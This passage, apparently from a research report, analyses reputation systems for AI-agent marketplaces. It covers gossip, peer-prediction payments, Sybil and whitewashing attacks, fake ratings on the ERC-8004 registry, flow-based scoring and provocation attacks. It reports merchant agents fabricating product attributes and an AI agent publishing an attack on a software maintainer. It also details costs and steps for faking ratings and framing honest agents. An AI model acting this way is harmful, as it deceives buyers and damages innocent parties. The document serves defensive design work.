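Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents more ways to protect themselves. Their system, RepuNet, has 20 GPT-4o mini agents that form opinions of each other from direct dealings and gossip, and can choose to keep or cut their connections. The researchers tested it in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game, with five runs of each. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

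| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip made almost no difference, so agents evidently learned most of what they needed from their own dealings. Such direct experience would limit the harm from false gossip in a small group that meets repeatedly, but it would help little in a large market where most partners are strangers.

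Ren and colleagues describe no payoff for lying in gossip either. About 90 percent of the gossip in their energy-saving scenario was positive, and a population that rarely criticises anyone could be especially vulnerable to a liar. False accusations would be rare at first, as in the row with 2 percent, so a judge would have good statistical grounds to believe the first agent to make one deliberately.

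Neither study therefore shows whether language-model agents will lie about others when they benefit from it. The closest evidence is about agents lying about their own products. Yang and colleagues told merchant agents to be honest, but under competitive pressure the agents still invented product attributes in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model. Agents may behave differently when reporting on competitors, but there is little reason to expect that a judge can prevent false reports just by telling agents to be honest.

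At least one public attack has occurred outside the laboratory. In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. It is uncertain how far a person directed the agent, so the case is poor evidence that agents do this on their own initiative. Either way, a judge that searched the web for Shambaugh's reputation would find an accusation from a party with a grievance.

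### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A judge may be able to reward honest reports, even if it never finds out what happened, by comparing one customer's report with another's. Economists call this method peer prediction.

The simplest scheme pays two customers of the same agent whenever their reports match. Suppose 5 percent of agents are defectors that cheat 60 percent of their customers, while honest agents disappoint 2 percent by accident. A customer with a bad experience can calculate that the agent is a defector with a probability of 61 percent. The chance that the other customer also had a bad experience is therefore

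0.61 × 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.02 ≈ 0.38.

The scheme pays customers when their reports match. Since the other customer was probably satisfied, a customer who had a bad experience has an incentive to hide it and claim to be satisfied too.

The judge can correct this by paying more when customers agree on a rare report. In this example, 4.9 percent of all experiences are bad, so the judge pays 1/0.049, or about 20.4, for a match on "bad" and 1/0.951, or about 1.05, for a match on "good". If the other customer is honest, the expected payments are as follows.

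| Customer's experience | Payment for reporting "good" | Payment for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Bad | 0.66 | 7.66 |

Honest reporting now earns the most in both cases. A customer who has a bad experience learns that the chance of another with the same agent is 38 percent rather than the usual 4.9 percent, and the payments reward reports that reflect such changes.

The payments also have to outweigh whatever the reporter could gain from lying. A satisfied customer loses only 0.36 by reporting "bad". If harming a rival is worth 5 to that customer, the judge must make all payments about 14 times larger, which brings the average payment to about 19 per report. The judge could recover the money by charging a fixed fee to report, but the fee would deter some honest customers from reporting.

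Collusion is a more serious problem, because the calculation assumes that the other customer is honest. Two customers who agree to always report "bad" collect 20.4 each, compared with an average of 1.34 for honest reporters. If everyone did this, "bad" would no longer be rare, and a judge that updated its payments would pay only about 1 for it. But a small ring of liars would hardly change the overall rate of "bad" reports, so the payment would stay high.

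The ring can profit even if the judge rarely pairs its members with each other. If the judge pairs reporters at random and the target is honest, members earn more by accusing the target than by telling the truth once they make up about 3 percent of the target's reporters, even without counting any benefit from the damage. Under the simple matching scheme, they would need to make up 49 percent. A small ring can profit because of the large payment that encourages real victims to come forward.

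### Penalties based on unreliable complaints

Yang and colleagues' marketplace doesn't reward complaints, and its penalties are meant to keep mistaken complaints from doing harm. If the platform instead deducted reputation in proportion to complaints, an honest seller's reputation would never fully recover. For example, if 5 percent of buyers complained by mistake, the platform deducted an amount equal to the complaint rate, and sellers regained a tenth of their missing reputation each round, an honest seller's reputation would settle at 0.5, or two and a half stars out of five.

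The threshold in their formula prevents this, and the platform can set it without knowing who is honest. The platform takes a value near the low end of all sellers' complaint rates as the honest rate, then adds a margin. Yang and colleagues expect this to work as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

Their model has no buyers who deliberately make false complaints, but such complaints, if targeted at one seller, could exceed the threshold quite easily. If 5 percent of buyers complain by mistake and the threshold is 7.5 percent, a rival needs to control only about 26 of a seller's 1,000 buyers to bring complaints up to the threshold. Any further complaints lower the seller's reputation.

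False complaints also damage a trusted seller's reputation the most, because the formula deducts more as reputation rises. With Yang and colleagues' settings, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per complaint above the threshold as one with no reputation. The larger deduction makes sense for genuine complaints, which become rarer as trust grows, but a rival's false complaints don't become rarer, so the most trusted honest sellers are the easiest to damage.

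False complaints spread over most of the market would have the opposite effect. If they raised the apparent honest rate from 5 to 8 percent, the platform would raise the threshold from 7.5 to 12 percent to keep the same proportional margin. If half of all misled buyers complain, a dishonest seller that the attackers left alone could mislead about one buyer in six without penalty, instead of one in eighteen. Accepting complaints only from buyers with a confirmed purchase would make attackers buy a product for each complaint, but that might not deter them much if the product is cheap.

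## False and discarded identities

The rival in the last example needs 26 buyers to complain about a competitor. If accounts are free, it can open 26 itself, and the platform will count 26 dissatisfied customers. This is called a Sybil attack, a name introduced in *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002). An agent can also use extra identities to praise itself or to pose as the recipients of its good deeds. It can escape a bad record by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing.

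### Why fake identities are hard to rule out

Douceur separates entities, such as people, companies or computers, from the identities they present. A judge that deals with others only through messages can see their identities but not the entities behind them. To find out whether two identities belong to different entities, it can ask a trusted authority, test them itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted.

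To show that two identities belong to different entities, a test has to require something that one entity couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. But entities differ in their resources, so a company with 1,000 servers can pass as 1,000 hobbyists with one server each. The judge must also test all the identities at once. Otherwise an attacker can use the same computer to solve a puzzle under one name after another and build up any number of identities.

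Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers is no safer. If three must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can then admit as many more as it likes.

Douceur concludes that a large system without a central authority can't rule out Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. The authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a system that identifies computers by internet address depends on whoever assigns the addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that an authority helps only if it gives each entity exactly one identity. Douceur offers no method for doing this, and in practice it takes a manual or in-person check.

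### Invented partners

Extra identities are especially useful to an agent that knows the judging norm. Two real agents can earn good labels by trading favours, which at least helps them both. An agent can also earn a good label alone by helping or refusing a dummy, an identity that it controls and that exists only for this purpose.

| Norm | Dummy the agent needs | Act that earns a good label |
|---|---|---|
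| Image Score | Any | Helping it |
| Simple Standing | Any, or a bad one | Helping any dummy, or refusing a bad one |
| Stern Judging | A good one, or a bad one | Helping the good one, or refusing the bad one |
| Shunning | A good one | Helping it |

A dummy with a bad label is easy to make, because all four norms give a bad label for refusing a good recipient. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a defector can then refuse its dummy whenever it needs to restore its own good label, instead of looking for real recipients with bad reputations.

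An agent can also use a dummy to get good labels under Image Score and Shunning. These norms seemed safer because they give good labels only for helping, which costs *c*, but helping a dummy costs much less. If the help is a payment, the agent moves money between its own wallets and loses only the network fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee at $0.017 on the blockchains where AI agents make most of their payments. A constant defector, which would earn nothing under these two norms without a dummy, can therefore earn almost *b* in every round.

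Under Shunning, as with favour trading, one of the agent's identities may first have to help a good outsider. The others can then become good by helping that identity.

Helping a good dummy earns a good reputation under all four norms, so an agent with dummies hardly needs to find out which norm the judge applies. A judge could look for recipients that deal with only one partner, but the agent can have its dummies deal with each other too.

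### Ratings in a public registry of AI agents

In the ERC-8004 registry, a reviewer needs no deposit, registration or previous dealings with the agent it rates, so anyone can add a reviewer by creating another wallet. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May 2026. They looked for groups of reviewers that one party might control, then removed those reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

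| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

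The flags depend on where reviewers got their money. A new wallet can't pay network fees until somebody sends it some of the blockchain's currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They treated reviewers with a common source as a candidate group, and linked groups across blockchains when the same address appeared on more than one chain. They ignored funding from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which often serve many unrelated users.

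Wallets funded from the same source may have different owners. Customers of one currency exchange may all receive their first coins from the same wallet, and a platform may set up wallets for its users. Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in registrations, where an account associated with one platform had received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. The method can also miss attackers who fund each wallet by a separate route. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

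The flagged reviewers' behaviour does suggest coordination. The largest groups moved from agent to agent, giving similar scores with the same descriptive tags. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts gave nearly all the ratings. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so coordinated ratings aren't always meant to inflate scores. Xiong and colleagues think automated seeding of the registry is a better explanation than independent reviews.

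Other evidence against the ratings doesn't depend on the flags. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8 percent of reviewers had made no payment of the usual kind for agent services during the study. Some may have used free services, but few of the ratings can be traced to a paying customer.

### The price of a better score

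If the registry limited ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, a single extreme rating could no longer move an agent's score to any value. An attacker could still submit many top ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and the highest possible rating is *v*. To raise the mean to a target *t*, the attacker needs

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*)

further top ratings, rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 needs 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 ratings of 100 to reach 90. At the median price on Base, these cost about five cents. Reaching 95 takes 60 ratings, or 16 cents.

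The cost of inflating a score rises only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. An agent with 2,000 ratings averaging 80 would need 2,000 fake ratings to reach 90, which would cost $5.40. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with one fake rating. Using the median rating instead of the mean would limit the effect of a few extreme ratings, but it would not stop an attacker with enough wallets.

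The sums at stake were also small. In Xiong and colleagues' payment data, the median agent on Base had received $0.70, though that is 259 times the price of a rating. The researchers did not investigate whether the manipulation cost anybody money.

They recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task. An attacker can satisfy this by having its fake customers pay its own agent. At the average fee of $0.017, these payments would raise the price of the 20 ratings from 5 to 39 cents. They also recommend limiting the combined influence of all reviewers who share a source of funds, and barring an owner's whole funding group from rating the owner's agent. This would make attackers hide where their money comes from, but it would also limit honest reviewers who happen to share a source.

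### Why no symmetric score is safe

Filters like these make an attack harder, but for a large class of scoring rules no filter can rule one out. A rule is *symmetric* if the scores stay the same when everyone's names are changed. Such a rule, like a plain average of ratings, uses only the pattern of who rated, paid or helped whom. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed that all symmetric rules are theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks, except useless ones such as a rule that gives everybody the same score.

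In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network by creating a fake twin for every agent and having the twins record the same dealings with each other that the real agents had. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it must give the highest-scoring agent's twin, which the attacker controls, the same score as the real agent.

On a public ledger, the attacker can see everything it needs to copy. At the median price, repeating all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the fake agents. A real attacker would rarely need to repeat them all, but the argument applies to symmetric rules of any complexity, including those that weight reviewers by their own reputation.

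### Measuring trust from a known starting point

The attacker's copy of the network fails if a buyer measures reputation outward from itself or from agents it already trusts. The copy isn't connected to the buyer, so the duplicate identities in it get no reputation. The attacker would need links from the buyer's side to its own, which it can't create just by adding identities.

One such rule uses *maximum flow*. It treats each past dealing as a pipe whose capacity is the size of the dealing. An agent's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the buyer through all the pipes. If the pipes leading into the attacker's group of identities can carry 3 units in total, no identity in the group can score more than 3, however many pipes the attacker adds within the group.

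This limits the score of each identity, but not the sum of their scores. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that an attacker can use one honest record many times. Suppose an attacker has done enough real work under one identity to score 3, and 100 fake identities claim to have worked for that identity. Each of them can also score 3. If others help anybody who scores 3, the attacker can get help 100 times for work it did once.

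Any recommendation carries some of this risk. An agent that a trusted partner recommends may be a real newcomer or one of the partner's own fake identities, and a rule based only on the pattern of dealings must treat both alike. Stannat and colleagues therefore accept that Sybil attacks may bring some profit, but want to limit it to a fixed multiple of the work the attacker has done, so an attacker would have to keep contributing to keep getting help. Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach to payments. In their design, an attacker can't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to its group by adding identities or inflating the links between them.

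### Anduin

Ramji and colleagues at Circle tested ratings of this kind on real payments. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar that AI agents mostly use to pay for services, and stands to gain if payment records become the basis of reputation.

The data come from x402, a protocol that lets a web service request payment and an agent pay without human involvement. They cover 157 days, from 23 March to 26 August 2026, and include 66 million payments by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The payments total only $6.1 million, and the median payment is one cent.

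Anduin rates a provider that a buyer has never used by looking for other buyers in common. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to provider P. Two other buyers have paid both P and an unfamiliar provider Q, one of them $8 to each and the other $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues compare three versions of the rating:

- *Strict flow* limits Q's score to the $4 that the buyer has itself spent with P.
- *Summed flow* applies that limit to each of the other buyers separately, so Q scores 4 + 1 = 5.
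- *Pooled flow* adds the two limits together and lets the larger buyer use most of the total, so Q scores 8.

If the other two buyers were fakes run by Q's owner, that owner would have had to pay P at least $4 for the first score, $5 for the second and $8 for the third. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three versions a fake provider's score can't exceed what its owner has paid to outside providers, however many identities the owner uses.

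Ramji and colleagues tested whether the ratings were useful by calculating them from 90 days of payments and checking which new provider each buyer chose in the next 30 days. They could include only 813 buyers, because most never paid again or didn't try an established provider that was new to them. The simulated attacker then added a fake provider and any number of fake buyers, and the researchers calculated the least it would have to spend for the fake provider to reach a given position in all 813 buyers' rankings.

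| Rating | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers who paid the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of those who share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Pooled flow predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting shared buyers, the standard method behind many recommendation systems, but an attacker must spend 23 times as much to reach first place. That cost is 20 percent of everything the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. The advantage is smaller for a place in the top 25, which costs 11 times as much as under the standard method and a little over 1 percent of the buyers' spending. First place with the largest buyer costs $291, though that buyer had spent $12,612.

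The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already pays. An attacker might violate this assumption by first selling the buyer a cheap, genuine service. Its fake buyers could then make their payments to that service, and the attacker would get the money back, minus fees.

The test also measures buyers' choices rather than their satisfaction. Ramji and colleagues treat a payment from an honest buyer as a sign of genuine service, but honest buyers also pay providers that cheat them. A provider that cheats real customers could therefore get a good rating from Anduin until enough of them stop coming back. Buyers would still need some record of complaints, which would be open to false reports.

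### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

A new provider has no Anduin rating until it receives payment from a buyer that shares a provider with somebody else. A cheat therefore gains nothing by dropping its name, but an honest newcomer also starts without a rating. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that when new names are free, no community can treat newcomers as well as established members and still keep everyone honest.

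The four norms' vectors don't specify a newcomer's starting label. If that label is good, an agent can refuse to help a good recipient, save *c*, and replace its resulting bad label by taking a new name. This whitewashing benefits the agent under all four norms whenever taking the new name reduces its payoff by less than *c*. If newcomers start with a bad label instead, a new name doesn't help a defector, but every honest newcomer receives no help until it earns a good label.

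In Friedman and Resnick's model, each member of a large population meets a random partner in every period. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A share α of the population leaves after every period, and newcomers replace them.

When names are permanent, members can deter cheating by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous period. With free names, a cheat can gain 1 and come back as a newcomer. Members could prevent this without distrusting newcomers if everyone stopped cooperating as soon as anybody cheated, but then one mistake or one malicious member would end cooperation for all. Punishing everyone for a limited time doesn't work either, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

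The alternative is to make newcomers pay their dues. When a newcomer meets an established member, the newcomer cooperates and the established member sometimes defects. To deter cheating, starting again must cost at least the 1 that a cheat gains. If errors are rare, this requires established members to defect against newcomers with a probability of

1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If α = 0.1, so that members stay for ten periods on average, the probability is 58 percent. The population then loses a fraction α / (2 − α), or 5 percent, of what full cooperation would bring. If members stay for five periods on average, it loses 11 percent.

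Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and people make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which established members exploit newcomers. The established members gain part of what the newcomers lose, so less is wasted than if both sides defected. For the same reason, they find that starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is less efficient, though it probably seems fairer.

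### Entry fees and certificates

A community can also charge for each new name, so that a whitewasher pays every time it returns while honest members pay only once. But the same fee burdens poor members more than wealthy ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a member expects to gain about 10 from its whole stay, and wealthy members feel a fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. The fee has to be above 100 to cancel a wealthy member's gain of 1 from cheating, but poor members won't join if it is above 10.

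The fee also has to rise with the value others entrust to an agent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an AI agent that compares the value it could take now with the reputation it would lose and the cost of building a new identity. If a good record is cheap to rebuild, an agent holding enough of other people's money has reason to take it and disappear.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a certificate that each person can get only once in each community. The issuer checks who is applying but signs the new name without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so nobody can connect the name with the person. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those names, so honest members choose certified ones and can be trusted from the start.

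For this to work with AI agents, the issuer needs to know what counts as one agent. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), methods that use biometrics or social ties to show that someone is a unique human don't work for agents, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. The paper suggests identifying agents by distinctive features of their models, statements from their operators, or forfeitable deposits, but notes that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. Certifying the person or company that operates the agents avoids having to count them, although someone who can cheaply set up new companies can still get more than one certificate.

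### What an AI agent's reputation describes

An agent can change while keeping its name. A language-model agent consists of a model and the software that turns the model's output into actions and gives it tools and memory (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). An operator can replace any of these parts. On ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can also sell, and the ratings are attached to the token's number. A customer could therefore rely on ratings given to a service with a different owner, model and prompt.

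In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation can't work for language-model agents. They say reputation depends on an identity that persists, behaves consistently, responds to penalties and is hard to replace. In their view, these agents lack such an identity because their parts can change at any time and they may not respond to penalties. They conclude that "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, rest on an incomplete analogy. They recommend observing agents' behaviour and restricting it in advance instead of punishing agents afterwards.

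The argument is strongest when a buyer uses the record to predict conduct. An operator can earn good ratings with an expensive, careful model and then switch to a cheap one. An identity check would confirm that the operator is the same, but wouldn't reveal the switch.

It is weaker where reputation is meant to deter cheating. Companies protect their names even as their staff change, because the owners lose money if customers leave. An agent's operator has the same reason to care about the agent's label, whether or not the model responds to penalties. *Tempting the Agent* notes that exclusion, legal liability and the cost of re-entry can discourage misconduct even when identification is imperfect. Models can respond to penalties too, but Yang and colleagues' merchant agents did so only when a note prompted them to reconsider. An operator could remove such a note, which supports Hu and colleagues'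 point that an agent's response to penalties may not last.

Hu and colleagues seem right that checking an agent's identity isn't enough, but wrong that reputation is useless. A label can still discourage misconduct if it belongs to an operator that would lose business over it and can't easily return under another name.

A judge could make the record more predictive by tying it to one version of the agent and starting a new record whenever the model or prompt changes. This would treat every update like a new name, so even an honest agent would have to earn trust again after each one. Operators would then have a reason to delay or hide improvements. The judge would also need a reliable way to detect changes, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that existing work has not fully solved the problem of verifiably linking an agent's code to its user and to whoever is responsible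 for it.

An option with fewer drawbacks is to keep separate records for the operator and the version. A new version from an operator with a good history could start with some trust, which it would lose quickly if its own results were poor. Memory is harder to handle because it can change with every job. Two copies of the same version may behave differently after a week with different customers, but a judge that started a new record each time an agent's memory changed would never build a usable record.

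Restricting agents in advance, as Hu and colleagues recommend, reduces how much buyers need to know about them. A buyer that releases payment only on delivery doesn't need to trust an unknown agent to deliver a file. But the buyer may not find out for months whether the legal advice in the file was good, and until then it has little evidence except the records of the agent and its operator.

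## Making an honest agent look like a defector

Accurate records can also turn buyers against an honest agent. A judge that checks the facts can expose a false accusation, but not provocation, in which an attacker draws its victim into actually doing something the norm condemns.

### Refusing a defector under Image Score

Under Image Score, a known defector can make an honest agent look like a defector by asking it for help and being refused. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls the underlying problem the scoring dilemma. Cooperation lasts only if agents refuse to help free riders, but agents who refuse lose reputation.

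Suppose *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the label depends only on the latest act, and other agents help only those with a good label. An honest agent that refuses to help a known defector saves 1 but gets a bad label, so it loses help worth 5 in the next round. It does better to help, and the defector gets 5 every time it asks.

If the judge instead scores agents by the share of requests they have accepted, attackers can lower an honest agent's score by repeatedly making requests it will refuse. An agent that has helped 100 times and never refused has a score of 100 percent. If known cheats then ask it for help 25 times and it refuses each time, its score falls to 80 percent, and the cheats lose nothing by asking.

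The damage also spreads to other agents. Once agent A has a bad label for refusing a defector, agent B is supposed to refuse A and gets a bad label for doing so, and agent C then has the same problem with B. Okada notes that an accidental refusal can start such a chain. Agents that help everybody escape these penalties, so they can become more common, and defectors can then exploit them. *A tale of two defectors* concludes that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur, whereas a standing strategy can. An attacker can start the chain with a request instead of waiting for an error.

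### A provoked refusal

Simple Standing and Stern Judging protect an agent that refuses a known defector. The protection depends on the judge knowing that the recipient is bad, so an attacker can get around it by misbehaving when the judge isn't observing.

1. The attacker privately promises the victim an hour of computing time and doesn't deliver it.
2. The attacker, which still has a good label, asks the victim for an hour in the market's public log.
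3. The victim refuses, because the attacker has just cheated it.

The victim's label depends on whether the judge saw the first step.

| Norm | Judge knows the attacker is bad | Judge missed the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad |

All four norms condemn refusing a good recipient, and a judge that missed the first step concludes that the donor did this. Okada calls the problem the dilemma of punishment, in which an observer accepts a refusal as justified only if it shares the donor's opinion of the recipient.

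The victim could protect its label by helping, which earns a good label under all four norms when the judge has missed the first step. But the victim has already lost the 5 it was promised, and by helping it gives up another 1 so that the attacker can gain 5. If it refused, the victim would save that 1 but lose 5 in the next round. A victim that considers only its payoff will therefore help, and the provocation then works as extortion.

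A judge can deter some provocation by watching more private dealings. Let *q* be the probability that it sees any one of them. By not delivering, the attacker saves *c*, but if the judge finds out, the attacker loses *b* during a round with a bad label. Let *h* be what the victim's bad label is worth to the attacker, and suppose the attacker doesn't need the help it asks for, so a refusal costs it nothing. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the victim gets a bad label only if the judge missed the first step. Provocation then pays when

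*c* + (1 − *q*)*h* > *qb*,

which is the same as

*q* < (*c* + *h*) / (*b* + *h*).

To deter a rival from provoking its victim, the judge has to see 20 percent of private dealings if harming the victim is worth nothing to the rival. The same rate deters a hypocrite who can choose its partners. The required rate rises to 60 percent if the harm is worth 5 to the rival, and to 84 percent if it is worth 20. A judge could therefore audit often enough to stop ordinary cheating but not often enough to stop rivals from provoking each other.

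Under Image Score and Shunning, even a judge that saw everything condemns the victim, so provocation benefits the attacker whenever *c* + *h* > *qb*. In the example, any *h* above 4 is enough, even if the judge sees every dealing. The attacker also gets a bad label, but a rival of the victim may accept that.

The attacker also writes the public request, and its wording matters when the judge is a language model. The models that Pires and colleagues tested excused fewer refusals when the account mentioned a concrete need. If the attacker claims urgent need, the judge might therefore not excuse the victim's refusal, even if it knows the attacker's record.

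### An audience that disagrees about the attacker

When reputations are private, the attacker doesn't have to hide its misconduct from everyone. It is enough for observers to disagree. Suppose a share *p* of them think the attacker is good, and all of them use a norm with the vector (*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄). Those who think the attacker is good judge the victim by the first two entries, and the others by the last two. The share that approves of the victim is therefore

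*pv*₁ + (1 − *p*)*v*₃ if it helps, and *pv*₂ + (1 − *p*)*v*₄ if it refuses.

The table applies this to the four norms. The last two columns show how much each choice reduces the victim's payoff when *p* = 0.5, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, assuming the victim's next potential helper is a random observer who helps only if it approves of the victim.

| Norm | Approve of helping | Approve of refusing | Victim's loss if it helps | Victim's loss if it refuses |
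|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Simple Standing | 1 | 1 − *p* | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shunning | *p* | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Stern Judging | *p* | 1 − *p* | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Under Image Score and Simple Standing, the victim must help its attacker to stay in good standing with everyone. Under Stern Judging, half of the observers condemn the victim whatever it does, so it does better to refuse. The attacker then damages the victim's reputation but gets no help. Shunning is the worst of the four norms for the victim, because its best choice is to help the attacker and half of the observers still disapprove.

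The split of opinion among observers that best suits the attacker also depends on the norm. Under Simple Standing, the victim loses *pb* by refusing and *c* by helping, where *p* is the share of observers who think well of the attacker, so it helps once *p* exceeds 20 percent. Under Stern Judging, the attacker does most damage when *p* is 0.6, because the victim then loses 3 whether it helps or refuses. At any other value, it can lose less by making the better choice. Under Shunning, the attacker does most damage when everyone knows it is bad, because the victim then loses 5 by refusing and 6 by helping.

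The formula also works for judges that don't follow one norm exactly. If the audience is evenly divided, the entries that Pires and colleagues measured imply that GPT-4o would favour a victim that helps in about 100 percent of verdicts and one that refuses in 44 percent. The figures are 98 and 7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 63 and 42 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, so all three judges would reward the victim for giving in.

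Okada's model suggests that such disagreements can destroy cooperation even without an attacker. The model's agents help everybody, nobody or only those they consider good. In each of the four situations, a norm can label the donor good or bad, leave its label unchanged or reverse it, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible norms. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, and a 1 percent chance of error in both acting and judging, Stern Judging maintains cooperation with public reputations but not with private ones, as in Pires and colleagues' simulation.

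When *b* is only 1.2 times *c*, just two of the 256 norms maintain cooperation with private reputations. One is Simple Standing. The other differs only in that a donor who helps a bad recipient keeps its current label. Under both norms, observers don't label an agent bad for helping someone they consider bad. Okada calls this principle generosity.

Generosity gives the victim the safe option of helping, but it doesn't excuse a refusal. The disagreements in Okada's model come from random errors, so much of the extra help goes to recipients who deserve it. If an attacker provoked the disagreements deliberately, that help would go to the attacker.

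Okada also finds a different solution, which works when *b* is at least twice *c*. An agent that refuses a good recipient keeps whatever label it had, while helping a bad recipient still earns a good label or leaves the label unchanged. The computing-time trader would therefore keep its good label after its refusal, and the attack would fail. However, the version that Okada analyses in most detail gives a bad label for refusing a *bad* recipient, so an attacker could frame honest agents by being openly bad and asking them for help. A good agent could also refuse good recipients without losing its label. Okada reports that this solution maintains cooperation from fewer starting populations than the other one.

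### Treating two groups differently

An attacker can divide other agents' opinions of it by treating some of them well and others badly. Researchers on computer networks call this a conflicting behaviour attack. Sun, Han and Liu (2008), in *Defense of trust management vulnerabilities in distributed networks*, include it among five attacks on the methods devices use to decide which others to trust. They study networks such as groups of mobile devices that pass on each other's messages. A malicious device might pass on messages for half of its neighbours and drop those of the other half.

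The mistreated devices lose messages and can also lose credibility, because their warnings contradict what the well-treated devices have experienced. Suppose each device reports on ten others, three of which are attackers. A mistreated device's reports then match a well-treated device's experience in only seven cases out of ten. If devices ignore any reporter that agrees with them less than 80 percent of the time, the well-treated devices will ignore every honest victim, even though the attackers have accused nobody.

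In a market, this makes provocation more effective. Agents the attacker has treated well see the victim refuse a partner they know to be reliable, so their own experience gives them reason to doubt the victim's explanation. The attacker has to earn their good opinion by helping them, but if *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, a single victim that gives in provides enough to offset five acts of help.

A judge might detect the attack by checking whether opinions of an agent differ by group. If everyone in one group reports good treatment and everyone in another reports bad treatment, the agent may be treating the groups differently, and both groups may be telling the truth. This check requires knowing who dealt with whom. It also requires ruling out a group of liars who have agreed on a story, because their reports would be just as consistent.

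### How people judge justified refusals

A judge may condemn a refusal despite knowing everything that would excuse it. This seems to have happened in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) to players who refused to help a planted player who refused to help others. The experiment ran for 16 rounds with 23 groups, each with six participants and one planted player. Twelve groups received information about the recipient's past decisions and about the people those decisions had affected. The other eleven received information only about the decisions.

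The additional information had no obvious effect, probably because everybody had watched all the earlier rounds, according to Milinski. Players could have known that refusing the planted player was justified, yet they still penalised those who did so. A provocateur therefore wouldn't need to hide anything from such judges. The refusers apparently expected the penalty, since they made up for it by refusing other players less often.

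More recent evidence is more favorable to the victim. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) collected 1,850 responses through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants imagined working in a restaurant where one colleague asked another to cover a night shift. Each read one of 18 versions, in which the two colleagues had good, bad or unknown reputations and the one who was asked either agreed or refused. Participants then rated how reliable, likeable and approachable that colleague was. The ratings fell into three clusters (good, neutral and bad), which the researchers used to work out how each act changes a reputation.

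| Donor's reputation before | After helping anyone | After refusing a good or unknown recipient | After refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Neutral | Good |
| Neutral | Good | Bad | Neutral |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

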